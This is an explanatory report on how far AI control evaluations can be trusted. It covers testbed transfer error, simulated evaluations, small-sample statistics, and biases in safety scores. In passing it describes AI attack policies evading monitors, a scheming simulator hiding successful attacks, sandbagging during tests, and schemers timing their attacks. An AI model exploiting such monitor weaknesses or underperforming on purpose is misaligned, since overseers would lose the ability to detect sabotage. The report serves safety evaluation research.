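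Testbeds and real deployments also differ in the permissions agents need. Redwood Research found that cutting off internet access in BashArena made three of the four side tasks impossible, while performance on the main tasks fell only from 59% to 55%. A blue team could therefore raise its score, with little loss of performance, through a restriction that might badly disrupt a company whose agents need the internet. Redwood Research calls a strategy "overpowered" if it works much better in the testbed than it would in a real deployment. Overpowered defences make the score too high, and overpowered attacks make it too low. The designers spent much of their effort removing both kinds, but they expect smarter models to find more of them, so a testbed that gives realistic results with today's models may not do so with next year's.

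A monitor may also have different evidence in other settings. In BashArena, turning off the firewall is almost certainly an attack because honest agents have no reason to do it. In a company whose agents manage firewalls, the same command would be much weaker evidence of an attack. The evidence can also change when the tasks stay the same. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on its tests of models before release. A monitor that did well by reading one model's reasoning may do worse with a successor whose reasoning reveals less.

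Testbeds also change over time. Redwood Research's *Public run IDs*, a list of the published runs behind its ranking of monitors and attackers, warns that many LinuxArena tasks have changed since April 2026 and that rerunning them would give different results. LinuxArena scores from different months may therefore not be comparable.

### Inspecting a plant without attacking it

Nuclear plant inspectors face a similar difficulty. They need to know whether a plant could withstand an armed assault, but they can't stage a full one on a running reactor. They start from a specific scenario, such as an attack with vehicle bombs on both land and water. A red team then carries out modified versions of parts of the attack, using as much of the plant's real infrastructure as it safely can. The inspectors combine the results into a judgment about the whole attack.

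A control evaluation can follow the same approach. To find out whether a model could plant a flaw in a company's software, a red team can have it work on the company's past code changes, on machines with no outside connection. The test uses the company's real code and monitor, but the company never deploys what the model writes.

The comparison with nuclear plant inspections is less favourable to BashArena and LinuxArena. When inspectors test part of an attack on a plant, the fences, cameras and guards are mostly the ones that real attackers would face. A purpose-built testbed replaces the whole site, so its results are more like those of a drill at a model plant. A company relying on those results also needs to argue that its own systems are similar enough to the testbed.

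Engineers typically limit how far they extrapolate from a test by stating a design basis, the set of conditions under which they rate a system as safe. A lift, for example, has a maximum load. The manufacturer must show that the lift is safe at every load up to that limit, and the owner must keep within it.

A design basis for a set of AI safeguards might state the kinds of task the agents may do, the largest number of tasks, and the highest rate of false alarms that reviewers can handle. Evaluators would test the safeguards under the worst conditions within those limits. The company would need a new evaluation to use its agents outside them.

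Setting a design basis is harder for an AI company than for a lift manufacturer. A heavier load is always a harder test of a lift, so engineers know which end of the range to test. The number of tasks and the rate of false alarms can be treated in much the same way, but codebases can't be ordered from easier to harder. Nobody knows in advance whether a payment system or a research cluster is the worse case for a given monitor, and the answer may depend on the attack. A company could limit the design basis to the exact systems it had tested, but then it would cover little else.

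### Simulating the environment

Olmo and colleagues propose testing safeguards on a company's own tasks without building a copy of its systems. In a simulated control evaluation, a language model simulates the environment. Companies usually have the records this requires, including transcripts of what their agents did and snapshots of their code.

The attack policy receives a main task and a side task, as in an ordinary control evaluation, and issues commands. The simulator writes the response that the real system would probably have given to each command, but never runs the command. The attack policy reads this response before choosing its next command, so its commands can differ from those of the agent in the company's records.

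The simulator's two main sources of information are a reference trajectory, which records every command and response from an honest agent doing the same main task, and a snapshot of the code, which the simulator can read and search. If the attack policy opens a file, the simulator can look up its contents. If a command depends on something that neither source records, such as the current state of a running service, the simulator has to make up a response consistent with the information it has.

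Two other kinds of model then read the finished transcript. Monitors score how suspicious it is, and a success judge estimates the probability that the side task would have worked. An ordinary testbed uses a program to check the outcome, but a simulation needs the judge because it has no real outcome to check. The judge can see the side task and the rules for scoring it, but the monitors can't see those rules.

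Simulators of this kind can make mistakes about how a system works, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) call "logic hallucination" in *AutoControl Arena*. They use ordinary program code to track facts that must stay consistent and a language model to generate the rest. Rates of risky behaviour in ten of their simulated scenarios had a correlation of 0.87 with rates in manually built tests. This is encouraging, but the correlation would be perfect even if every simulated rate were 20 points too high.

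To measure the error, Olmo and colleagues needed an environment where they could also run real attacks, so they used LinuxArena as a stand-in for a deployment. The simulator predicted what would happen there, and they ran real attacks to check the predictions. They used 1,000 pairs of main and side tasks, spread evenly over LinuxArena's ten environments. For each pair they collected two simulated attacks, two real ones and one honest run. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the attacks, and OpenAI's stronger GPT-6 Astra was the simulator.

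For comparison, they ran 1,000 attacks in BashArena with the same attacking model and treated the results as a prediction for LinuxArena. A company does much the same when it uses a testbed score as an estimate for its own agents. Five OpenAI models of different strengths, from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.6 Sol, served as monitors in both testbeds. The main results use an audit budget of 5%.

### The size of the error

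The simulation predicted LinuxArena safety scores with a root mean squared error of 3.6 percentage points, while BashArena's error was 10.1 points.

Root mean squared error measures the typical size of errors, giving extra weight to large ones. Suppose the predictions for five monitors were wrong by +2, −3, +4, −1 and +5 points. The average of these errors is 1.4 points because the positive and negative errors partly cancel. Squaring them removes the signs, giving 4, 9, 16, 1 and 25. The average of the squares is 11, and the square root of 11 is about 3.3, so the root mean squared error is about 3.3 points.

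An error of 10.1 could therefore mean that BashArena was about ten points off for every monitor, or that it was five points off for four of them and 20 points off for the fifth. The study also drew separate samples of tasks for the prediction and the outcome, so even a perfect simulator would have shown some error from random variation.

An error of ten points matters most when the score is high. If a company's score is 85%, the true figure could be 75% or 95%. The probability that an attack succeeds undetected before one is detected would be 25% in the first case and 5% in the second, a fivefold difference. With an error of 3.6 points, the true figure would be between 81.4% and 88.6%, and the probability between about 19% and 11%. These are typical errors, not maximum ones, so the true figure could fall outside either range.

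Running more attacks in BashArena would not have solved the problem. Simulated attacks on LinuxArena tasks predicted the safety scores there more accurately than 1,000 real attacks in BashArena once the simulation had used roughly 46 task pairs, 4.6% as many as the full set.

The models' strategies help explain why. The researchers sorted attacks into groups and gave more weight to groups with more undetected successes in LinuxArena. BashArena's undetected successes covered about 8% of LinuxArena's strategies by weight, compared with 90% for the simulation. BashArena did better on the attackers' reasoning, covering 79%. The attacking model seems to have thought about sabotage in similar ways in both testbeds but found different opportunities. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BashArena, because the study formed the groups without using its attacks.

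Attack strategies from BashArena were still somewhat useful. In another experiment, Olmo and colleagues gave a small monitor descriptions of attack strategies from one of three sources and tested it on new LinuxArena attacks. They scored its performance at low false-alarm rates, with 1 being perfect. The monitor scored 0.767 with strategies from BashArena, 0.841 with simulated ones and about 0.851 with strategies from real attacks in the same environment.

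The 10.1-point figure may also leave out part of the error that a company would face. The researchers set all the audit thresholds using the same honest runs from LinuxArena. A company that relied on BashArena alone would use honest BashArena runs instead. If honest work looks more suspicious in BashArena than at the company, that threshold would flag less than 5% of honest work after deployment and might miss more attacks. The opposite would happen if honest work looks less suspicious in BashArena.

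### Did BashArena overstate or understate safety?

The direction of the error matters more here than its size, because a ten-point error could mean that the evaluations overstate safety or that they understate it. Olmo and colleagues report only the size, because their main measure squares each error and so removes its sign. The sign could also differ from one monitor to another.

An appendix gives an indirect clue. For 49 groups of attack strategies, it lists how often attacks succeeded without being flagged in LinuxArena, averaged over the five monitors, and the rate predicted from BashArena, which is about 30% for most groups. The prediction was too high for 39 groups, too low for nine and matched the actual rate for one. Weighted by the number of attacks in each group (502 in total), the predicted rate averages 30% and the actual rate about 18%.

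BashArena therefore made undetected success look more common than it was in LinuxArena. Overall, only 25.5% of LinuxArena attacks completed the side task, so the rate of undetected success could not have reached 30% even if the monitors had caught nothing.

This suggests that BashArena understated safety, but it isn't conclusive, because the safety score also depends on how many attacks the monitors catch, including attacks that would have failed. If 30% of attacks succeed unnoticed, the monitors can catch at most the other 70%, so the score can't be above 70%. With 18% succeeding unnoticed, the LinuxArena score would be above 70% if the monitors caught more than about 41% of attacks. If they caught fewer, BashArena could have overstated safety despite its higher rate of undetected success. The calculation also treats the five monitors as one, and the pattern might not hold for each of them.

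Even a clear answer would apply only to this pair of testbeds. If BashArena's score is too low as a prediction for LinuxArena, a company whose work is more like BashArena's would get too high a score by testing on LinuxArena. Transfer error therefore gives no general reason to think that control evaluations overstate or understate safety, but it is a reason to attach a wide margin of error to any score from a testbed that differs from the work being assessed.

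### When averages match by accident

The simulation's best-looking result is its average attack success rate, which the judge estimated at 25.4% for simulated attacks, compared with 25.5% for real ones. However, the averages can match even when the individual predictions are poor. If one attack really succeeds 10% of the time and another 40%, a simulator that swaps the two rates still predicts the correct average of 25%, but it is wrong by 30 points on each attack.

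Errors did cancel in the study, but for individual pairs of main and side tasks, the simulation's typical error in the success rate was 19.2 points, after allowing for random differences between repeated runs. Giving every pair the average rate would have produced a typical error of 35.5 points, so the simulation removed about 71% of the squared error (1 − (19.2/35.5)² ≈ 0.71). The simulation can help identify which tasks are dangerous, but its errors are too large to support a claim about any one of them.

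Five of the 92 side tasks accounted for about half of the simulation's total squared error in success rates. The simulation also underrepresented one strategy, which appeared in 0.77% of simulated attacks compared with 1.99% of attacks in LinuxArena.

The researchers tested the success judge on records of real attacks whose outcomes they knew. It was very good at telling successes from failures, but it overestimated the average success rate by 3.7 points. It overestimated the rate in nine of the ten environments.

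This makes the match between 25.4% and 25.5% look partly lucky. If the judge overcounted successes at the same rate for simulated attacks, only about 21.7% of them would really have worked. The simulator would then have made attacks fail too often, and the judge's overcounting would have hidden the error. But the judge may have scored simulated transcripts differently, and Olmo and colleagues say they can't separate the two errors precisely. A company that switched to a more accurate judge might therefore get a worse overall estimate.

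The safety score can also be wrong when both the success rate and the catch rate are right. Suppose that 25 of 100 attacks succeed and the monitor flags 50. If it flags all 25 successful attacks, the safety score is 50/50, or 100%. If it flags none of them, the score is 50/75, or 66.7%. A simulator must therefore predict which attacks the monitor catches, as well as how many. The simulator did this fairly well, accounting for 78% of the variation in safety between environments and 95% of the variation between categories of side task. These differences matter because an attacker may be able to choose the environment or side task.

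A simulation can look more realistic but predict less accurately. When the researchers had the simulator criticise and revise its own output, the transcripts became harder to tell from real ones but the predictions got worse, apparently because the simulator added plausible network problems that the real environment didn't have. A company that judged its simulator only by how real the transcripts looked could have chosen the less accurate version.

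### The missing test against a live deployment

The study shows that one testbed can be a poor guide to another and that simulation can do better. It can't show how large either method's error would be in a working company, because LinuxArena is a testbed too. Redwood Research helped build both BashArena and LinuxArena, and agents in both give commands on Linux systems, so BashArena might well differ more from a company's internal systems than it does from LinuxArena.

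The simulator's task may also have been easier than it would be in a company. LinuxArena has precise side tasks and scoring rules, which the judge could read. A company would have to write its own and might leave out an important kind of harm. The researchers also developed the simulator partly on a few LinuxArena tasks, although they kept the rest for the test.

They made a first attempt to go further by using records of AI agents at work inside Redwood Research. The simulator continued each session from a point partway through, and another model tried to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. It was wrong 41% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The simulated sessions also resembled the real ones more closely than LinuxArena's honest runs did. But the records contained no attacks, so this test couldn't show whether the simulator would predict safety correctly.

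For ordinary misbehaviour, researchers can check a simulation against real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to estimate how often a new model would misbehave, then compared the estimates with the rates after its release. The simulation was informative, and it clearly outperformed simpler methods for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was still informative when it started from public chat data instead of private records.

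That success doesn't carry over directly to control evaluations. Williams and colleagues measured what models do when nobody has told them to misbehave. Deployment produces many examples of ordinary misbehaviour to count, but nobody has a similar record of competent sabotage. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) notes that evaluators have no real examples of the harm a monitor should catch, especially before deployment, so they have to create their own.

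The two kinds of simulation also need to be realistic in different ways. A test of a model's inclinations fails if the model detects the test and behaves better as a result. In a control evaluation, the attacker is instructed to attack, so detecting the simulation matters much less. But the simulator must reproduce small details of permissions and system behaviour accurately, because they can determine whether an attack works and what traces it leaves.

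Simulation also introduces a new way for a safety score to be too high. The method assumes that the simulator is trustworthy, but a scheming simulator could help the attacker by making successful attacks look like failures. Olmo and colleagues could have noticed this in their study because they also ran real attacks. A company that used simulation because it couldn't run real attacks would have no such check, and the researchers don't yet know how to get reliable results from an untrusted simulator. This could become a serious limitation, because the simulator in their study was a stronger model than the attacker.

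Long contests between red and blue teams could cause a similar problem without any scheming. If a red team keeps the attacks that do best in simulation, it may select ones that exploit the simulator's mistakes and would fail on a real system, which would make the score too low. A blue team could also exploit those mistakes and make the score too high.

Another option is to test the real system under supervision. Redwood Research describes a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from METR stress-tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. This avoids having to predict results in one environment from results in another, but it requires a company to give outsiders a lot of access, and the testers still can't carry out the most harmful attacks.

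### What this means for the older coding scores

The 2023 coding-backdoor results are further from today's deployments than BashArena is from LinuxArena. *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research* explains that these older settings usually combined problems from APPS, a public collection of programming exercises, with the researchers' own definition of a backdoor. In the original study, GPT-4 wrote short solutions, the weaker GPT-3.5 checked them, and GPT-4 also stood in for the human reviewer.

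Almost everything that could affect the score has since changed. A modern agent issues dozens of commands in a large system, so it has more ways to do harm and leaves more evidence. Real reviewers may be better or worse than GPT-4 was at spotting a backdoor. BashArena's error was about ten points even though the attacking model and the monitors stayed the same. The error in using an APPS score to predict results at a modern company is unlikely to be smaller, but no study has measured it, and its direction is unknown.

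There is still little data for measuring how well results in one setting predict results in another. Redwood Research's list of runs includes ten models that attacked in both an APPS setting and LinuxArena, with 60 attacks per model in LinuxArena but only three in APPS. With three attacks, the share caught can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, which is too coarse to detect an error of ten percentage points.

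A developer therefore shouldn't use a percentage from the coding-backdoor study as an estimate of its own safety. The study's comparisons between safeguards may apply more widely, since one method can be better than another in many environments even if the scores change. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues provide some support for this in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026). They used artificial records of scheming to choose instructions for monitors, then tested the monitors in more realistic environments. Instructions that ranked higher on the artificial data generally did better in the new environments. With one of the two artificial datasets, however, the top-ranked instructions did slightly worse than the middle-ranked ones, though the difference was within the margin of error.

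But rankings can also reverse, as in *AutoRed*, where the optimised monitor did worse than a simple untuned rule on new tasks. Storf and colleagues' monitors seem to have avoided this because they had learned signs of scheming common to several environments. Before relying on an old ranking, a company would need to repeat the comparison on tasks like its own.

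## What a limited number of trials can show about a large deployment

Even when a test uses the right environment, it covers far fewer tasks than the deployment it represents. Greenblatt and colleagues imagine a six-month deployment in which AI agents do 200 million potentially dangerous tasks, each of which would take a person about two hours. Reviewers can audit one million of these tasks, or 0.5%, with about 1,000 person-years of work. By comparison, Olmo and colleagues based their results on 1,000 pairs of main and side tasks.

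### A clean result from 1,000 attacks

If a red team runs 1,000 independent attacks and none succeeds unnoticed, the true success rate may still be above zero. The upper limit at 95% confidence is about 0.3%. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, all 1,000 fail with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3% and less for any higher *p*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication divide three by the number of patients to estimate the upper 95% confidence limit on its risk. This "rule of three" is accurate enough when there are more than 30 patients.

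The harm that a rate of 0.3% would allow depends on how often the model attacks. The table is based on an assumed one attack per 10,000 tasks, or 20,000 attacks over the six months.

| Attacks in the test, none successful | Upper limit on the success rate | Undetected successes this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 6 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 |

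If the model attacked on every task, a success rate of 0.3% would mean 600,000 successful attacks. To lower the limit to one successful attack, the red team would need to run 600 million attacks with no successes, which is three times the number of tasks in the deployment.

These totals assume that the company keeps running the model after catching it. If the company shuts the model down at the first catch, the size of the deployment matters much less, and the main question is whether an attack succeeds before then. Suppose the safeguards caught 600 of the 1,000 attacks and the other 400 failed undetected. With a success rate of 0.3% and a catch rate of 60%, the chance that a success comes first is 0.3/60.3, or about 0.5%, however many tasks follow. If the safeguards caught only ten attacks and the other 990 failed undetected, the chance is 0.3/1.3, or 23%. Both evaluations would have a safety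 score of 100% under either counting rule.

A quick shutdown also doesn't help if many copies attack before anyone responds to the first alarm. If each attack independently has a 0.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 50% for 231 attacks and 95% for 1,000.

Small samples also make it hard to stay within the audit budget. With 1,000 honest runs, an evaluator who wants to flag 0.5% of honest work has to set the threshold using the five most suspicious runs. That threshold could easily flag anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2% of honest work in practice. In the imaginary deployment, that would be between 400,000 and 2.4 million false alarms, while reviewers can handle one million audits.

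Audits during the deployment would provide more data, but they have the same limitation. If reviewers picked their million tasks at random, always recognised sabotage and found none, the upper bound from the rule of three would still be 600 sabotaged tasks out of the 200 million.

To study rare attacks without running 200 million tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues suggest testing only the tasks on which the saboteur would attack. A mathematical model then combines the measured success and catch rates with the expected number of attacks. They also allow the evaluation 10% of the deployment's computing power and human labour. That is enough computing power for about 20 million tasks, so the evaluation could run 60,000 attacks. In their scenario, making that many attacks informative and independent is harder than finding the computing power to run them.

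### The evidential ceiling

The rule of three gives a limit on the success rate, but a developer also wants to know how much a clean result should change its view of whether the system is safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this for tests of harmful model outputs. It defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a system is unsafe, given a fixed testing budget.

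The calculation compares an unacceptable harm rate, *p*ᵤ, with an acceptable one, *p*ₛ. After *n* independent trials with no harm, the likelihood ratio is:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

A developer updates its prior odds that the rate is unacceptable by multiplying them by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the clean result was equally likely whether the rate is acceptable or unacceptable, so it isn't evidence for either. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more the result favours the acceptable rate.

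Kaur considers 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. A developer that initially considered the two rates equally likely would lower its probability of the unacceptable rate from 50% to about 44%, which is hardly enough to justify a decision.

Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of clean trials needed to reach a chosen ratio, τ:

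*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)] ≈ −ln τ / (*p*ᵤ − *p*ₛ)

When the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, dividing the odds that a system is unsafe by ten takes 458 clean trials at an unacceptable rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. The right value of τ depends on the stakes. If a company thinks that deploying an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and it starts with even odds, it should want the odds divided by 100. At an unacceptable rate of 0.1%, that takes 9,204 clean trials.

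The same formula gives the lowest unacceptable rate for which a test of limited size can be informative enough. A test of at most 100,000 trials cannot even halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about one in 72,000. With the 1,000 attacks of a typical control evaluation, a clean result can divide the odds by ten only if the unacceptable rate is at least about 0.46%. Cooper Stickland's suggested target, an attack success rate of 0.1%, is well below that.

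Above the boundary, a clean result can be strong evidence. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, 520 clean trials divide the odds of the unacceptable rate by almost 14. A single failure in 520 trials would also favour the acceptable rate, because about five failures would be expected at the higher rate and two or three at the lower one. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, since it multiplies the odds by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by only 1.3.

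Most published safety scores are between 50% and 95%, so undetected successes are common and a few hundred attacks are enough to measure them roughly. The limited number of trials becomes a problem when a developer wants to claim that its safeguards almost never fail. That claim is also different from saying that an attack can't work, which no number of failed attempts can prove, although a single reproducible success proves that it can.

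### Strong red teams and many trials

Kaur extends the formula from a fixed list of prompts to any procedure by replacing the two harm rates with the procedure's probabilities of success against an unsafe system and against a safe one. The table measures evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe. The success rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

| Independent trials, none successful | Success against unsafe systems | Success against safe systems | Odds divided by | Bits |
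|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 | 0.38 |
| 1 red-team campaign | 90% | 10% | 9 | 3.17 |
| 5 red-team campaigns | 90% | 85% | 7.6 | 2.92 |
| 5 red-team campaigns | 90% | 10% | 59,049 | 15.85 |

A single campaign in the second row provides as much evidence as about 4,400 of the fixed prompts. A red team that nearly always beats unsafe systems would probably have beaten this one if it were unsafe, so its failure is strong evidence of safety. A fixed prompt that works once in 1,000 tries would probably have failed even if the system were unsafe. The red team in the third row also has a high success rate, but it beats almost every system, safe or unsafe, so five of its failures provide less evidence than one failure by the more discriminating team.

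Each of these trials is a whole campaign, which may include hundreds of probes. An expert who adapts each probe to the results of the last has run one trial. To run a second, someone else has to start again without seeing the first expert's work. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method by counting each probe as a separate trial.

Kaur doesn't discuss control evaluations, so applying the argument to them is an inference. The unsafe system would be a set of safeguards that a competent schemer could beat, and a trial would be a red team's complete attempt to build an attack policy that beats them. A thousand runs of one attack policy would then belong to a single trial. They give a precise estimate of that policy's success rate but little evidence about whether another red team would have found a better policy. With Griffin and colleagues' basic instructions, 0.2% of completed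 attacks got past the monitor, compared with 23% for their best attacks. Ten times as many runs with the basic instructions would have narrowed the interval around 0.2%.

A developer with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from a second independent red team than from another 10,000 runs by the first. How much more depends on the 90% and 10% figures, which somebody has to measure. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference system already known to be unsafe. In a control evaluation, this could mean planting a serious weakness in the safeguards without telling the red team, then seeing whether the team finds a way through.

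Such a test would need many planted weaknesses. If the red team beat nine of only ten sets of flawed safeguards, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 55% to almost 100%. If the true rate were 55%, and the rate against adequate safeguards were still 10%, a failed campaign would only halve the odds that the safeguards are inadequate. Planted weaknesses might also be easier to find than natural ones, in which case the test would overstate the red team's ability.

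The red team's success rate against adequate safeguards is even harder to measure. It depends partly on how much help evaluators give the red team. Suppose this help raises that rate from 10% to 50%, and the rate against inadequate safeguards from 60% to 90%. A failed campaign then divides the odds that the safeguards are inadequate by 5 instead of 2.25, while a successful one multiplies them by only 1.8 instead of 6. This fits Shlegeris's argument that conservative assumptions make high scores more informative than low ones. But if more help raised the rate against adequate safeguards to 85% and left the other rate at 90%, a failed campaign would divide the odds by only 1.5.

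Sandbagging would weaken the argument for repeated campaigns. If the attacking model deliberately underperforms whenever it detects a test, every campaign may fail for the same reason, and a fifth failure adds little evidence to the first. A positive control wouldn't reveal the problem if the reference model performs at full ability and the attacking model doesn't. Independent red teams would therefore need different elicitation methods as well as different people.

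### Learning from near misses

Kaur's figures for rare harms assume that each trial gives only a yes or a no. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test question by estimating the probability that it produces a harmful answer. Two questions might both get harmless answers on the first try, even though one produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries and the other once in a million. The researchers fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale and extrapolate it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

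In one study, researchers used 900 questions to predict the worst among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all such tests in the study, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A tenfold error is large, but a test that recorded no harmful answers might have given no forecast.

An evaluator could try something similar with a monitor's suspicion scores. If the monitor catches all 1,000 attacks but some score barely above the audit threshold, an undetected attack in deployment seems more likely than if every score is far above it. No study cited here has tested this on a control evaluation. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment questions come from the same distribution, and they studied adversaries who don't adapt. A schemer would choose when to attack, so its attacks wouldn't be a random sample from the distribution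 the evaluator tested.

Some dangerous tasks may not appear in the sample at all. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the probability that at least one of *n* questions in a deployment is riskier than a given threshold:

probability = 1 − (share of questions at or below the threshold)ⁿ

If one task in 10,000 offers an unusually good opportunity for sabotage, a random test of 1,000 tasks has only a 9.5% chance of including at least one. A deployment of 200 million tasks would include about 20,000 such tasks.

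### The lowest score and the average

Evaluators often summarise many results in one number, and the way they do this can bias the score even when every trial is sound.

The first bias comes from taking the lowest score among several attack strategies, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low by chance. Suppose a red team tries ten strategies, 100 times each, and the safeguards' true score is 90% against each strategy. Each measured score has a standard error of three percentage points. On average, the lowest of the ten will be about 85.4%, or 1.54 standard errors below the true score, so the evaluation understates safety by almost five points.

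Trying more strategies increases this bias. With 50 equally good strategies, the expected lowest score is about 83%, so a blue team would be penalised for facing a more thorough red team. The bias shrinks with more runs, and with 1,000 runs of each of the ten strategies, the expected lowest score is 88.5%. The bias also nearly disappears when one strategy is clearly the best. If the true score is 80% against one strategy and 90% against the other nine, the expected lowest score is just under 80%.

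Evaluators can correct this with few extra trials by rerunning the strategy with the lowest score and reporting only the new runs. In the example with ten equal strategies, the new score would average 90%. This method can err slightly in the other direction, because chance may lead the evaluator to rerun a strategy that is not really the best one.

The second bias comes from averaging over tasks with different levels of risk. Suppose attacks succeed unnoticed 2% of the time on 90% of tasks and 30% of the time on the other 10%. The average is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. That figure is correct if attacks are spread evenly over the tasks, but the rate is 30% if they all fall in the riskier 10%. In that case, an evaluation that reports only the average overstates safety.

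The measured average also depends on the mix of tasks in the test. If the weaker group makes up 10% of the deployment but only 2% of the test, the measured average falls to about 2.6%.

Differences of this size occur in LinuxArena, where Olmo and colleagues found that safety varied between categories of side task with a standard deviation of 20.2 percentage points. An evaluator who knew the overall average exactly and applied it to each category would typically be about 20 points off. Olmo and colleagues warn that an overall score can hide categories or environments where the safeguards are much weaker.

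The two biases could partly cancel in a given evaluation, but more runs reduce only one of them. Additional runs shrink the error in the lowest score and make the 4.8% figure more precise, but they do not affect the gap between 4.8% and 30%.

### When trials aren't independent

The rule of three and Kaur's formulas assume independent trials. Attacks on the same task, or with the same side task, tend to succeed or fail together, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. This correlation doesn't bias the score, but it makes the score less certain than it looks and makes it more likely that no attacks succeed just by luck.

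Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research. If the trials come in groups of average size *m*, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, then:

effective number of trials = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0, every trial counts in full. With ρ = 1, each group counts as one trial.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) estimates ρ for a related kind of failure. Khurdi ran nine models repeatedly on 20 business-software tasks and compared the databases before and after each run to see whether the agent had made an unauthorised and irreversible change. Nobody had told the models to cause damage, so these were ordinary failures rather than attacks. Across 100 model-task combinations, the correlation between runs of the same combination was about 0.21.

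At that correlation, 16 runs of one task provide about as much information on the overall failure rate as four runs of different tasks. If attacks in a control evaluation were equally correlated, 1,000 attacks spread over LinuxArena's 92 side tasks would be equivalent to roughly 320 independent ones, and the upper limit after a clean result would rise from 0.3% to about 0.9%. Spread over BashArena's four side tasks, they would be equivalent to only about 19, and the limit would be around 15%. These figures are rough because the correlation comes from accidental damage, and Kaur warns that putting an effective number of trials into an exact formula is only an approximation.

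The right grouping depends on what the developer wants to conclude. If only the four harms in BashArena mattered, the developer would not need to treat them as a sample of possible harms, and the drop to 19 wouldn't apply. But four examples are very few for a conclusion about harms in general, however many times the developer tests each one.

Repeating a task is still useful for finding out whether it is dangerous. No combination in Khurdi's confirmatory tests caused damage every time. Among 13 combinations that sometimes did, a single run would have missed the problem 80% of the time on average. Khurdi's estimate from a separate set of models was lower, at 57.5%, but it rests on only five combinations, fewer than the minimum Khurdi had set in advance. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 made a change that needed prior approval in five of 32 runs. A single run would miss this 84% of the time, and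 18 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

An evaluator therefore has to divide a fixed number of runs between new tasks, to improve the overall estimate, and repeats, to find out which tasks are dangerous. Olmo and colleagues did some of each, and the repeats let them separate variation between runs from variation between tasks. They calculated their confidence intervals by resampling main tasks, keeping all of each task's runs together.

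Other tools make the same kind of adjustment. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that widens the standard error when results in a group rise and fall together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, resamples whole groups. Even these corrections may fail for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual confidence intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and favours a Bayesian model that represents the groups. The problem is most extreme when every attack fails. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if 20 failed attacks proved that no attack could succeed, and ρ cannot be estimated from the outcomes because they are all the same.

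### Reporting by group

Reporting results separately for each group of tasks would fix much of the averaging problem. In the earlier example, a reader would see rates of about 2% and 30% instead of 4.8%, and could calculate the risk for a different mix of tasks. Drug regulators already expect something similar. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three to groups of patients, such as those of one age or sex, as well as to a whole trial.

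Dividing attacks into groups makes the estimate for each group less precise. If 100 attacks include only ten from the weaker group and three of those succeed, the 95% interval for that group runs from about 7% to 65%, so the group looks dangerous but it is unclear how dangerous. If none of 1,000 attacks succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.3% overall, but about 3% for each of ten groups of 100. Choosing the worst group after seeing the results also brings back the bias in the lowest score. *evalci* includes corrections for multiple comparisons, and evaluators can rerun the worst group as they would the worst strategy.

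The ten groups are very unlikely to all have rates as high as their 3% limits, so averaging those limits overstates how high the overall rate could plausibly be. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen to be conservative can backfire in later calculations, and recommends using the whole range of uncertainty instead.

If none of 1,000 attacks succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.3%, or 60 successes in 20,000 attempts. A Bayesian who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would expect about 20 successes, and one who began with the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, would expect about ten. The starting assumption matters a lot when no successes have been observed, so an evaluator who reports an expected number of successes should say which one they used.

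Confidence intervals can't help if readers don't know what the evaluator counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can produce harm (0.33% to 3.09% at 95% confidence), but not the share of responses that are harmful, which matters more to users.

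A control evaluation could leave the same gap if it reports attacks but not how many shared a task, strategy or red team. Kaur proposes a template for reporting exact counts, the unit of each trial, the number of repeats and the correlation between them. Evaluators should already have this information or be able to estimate it. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

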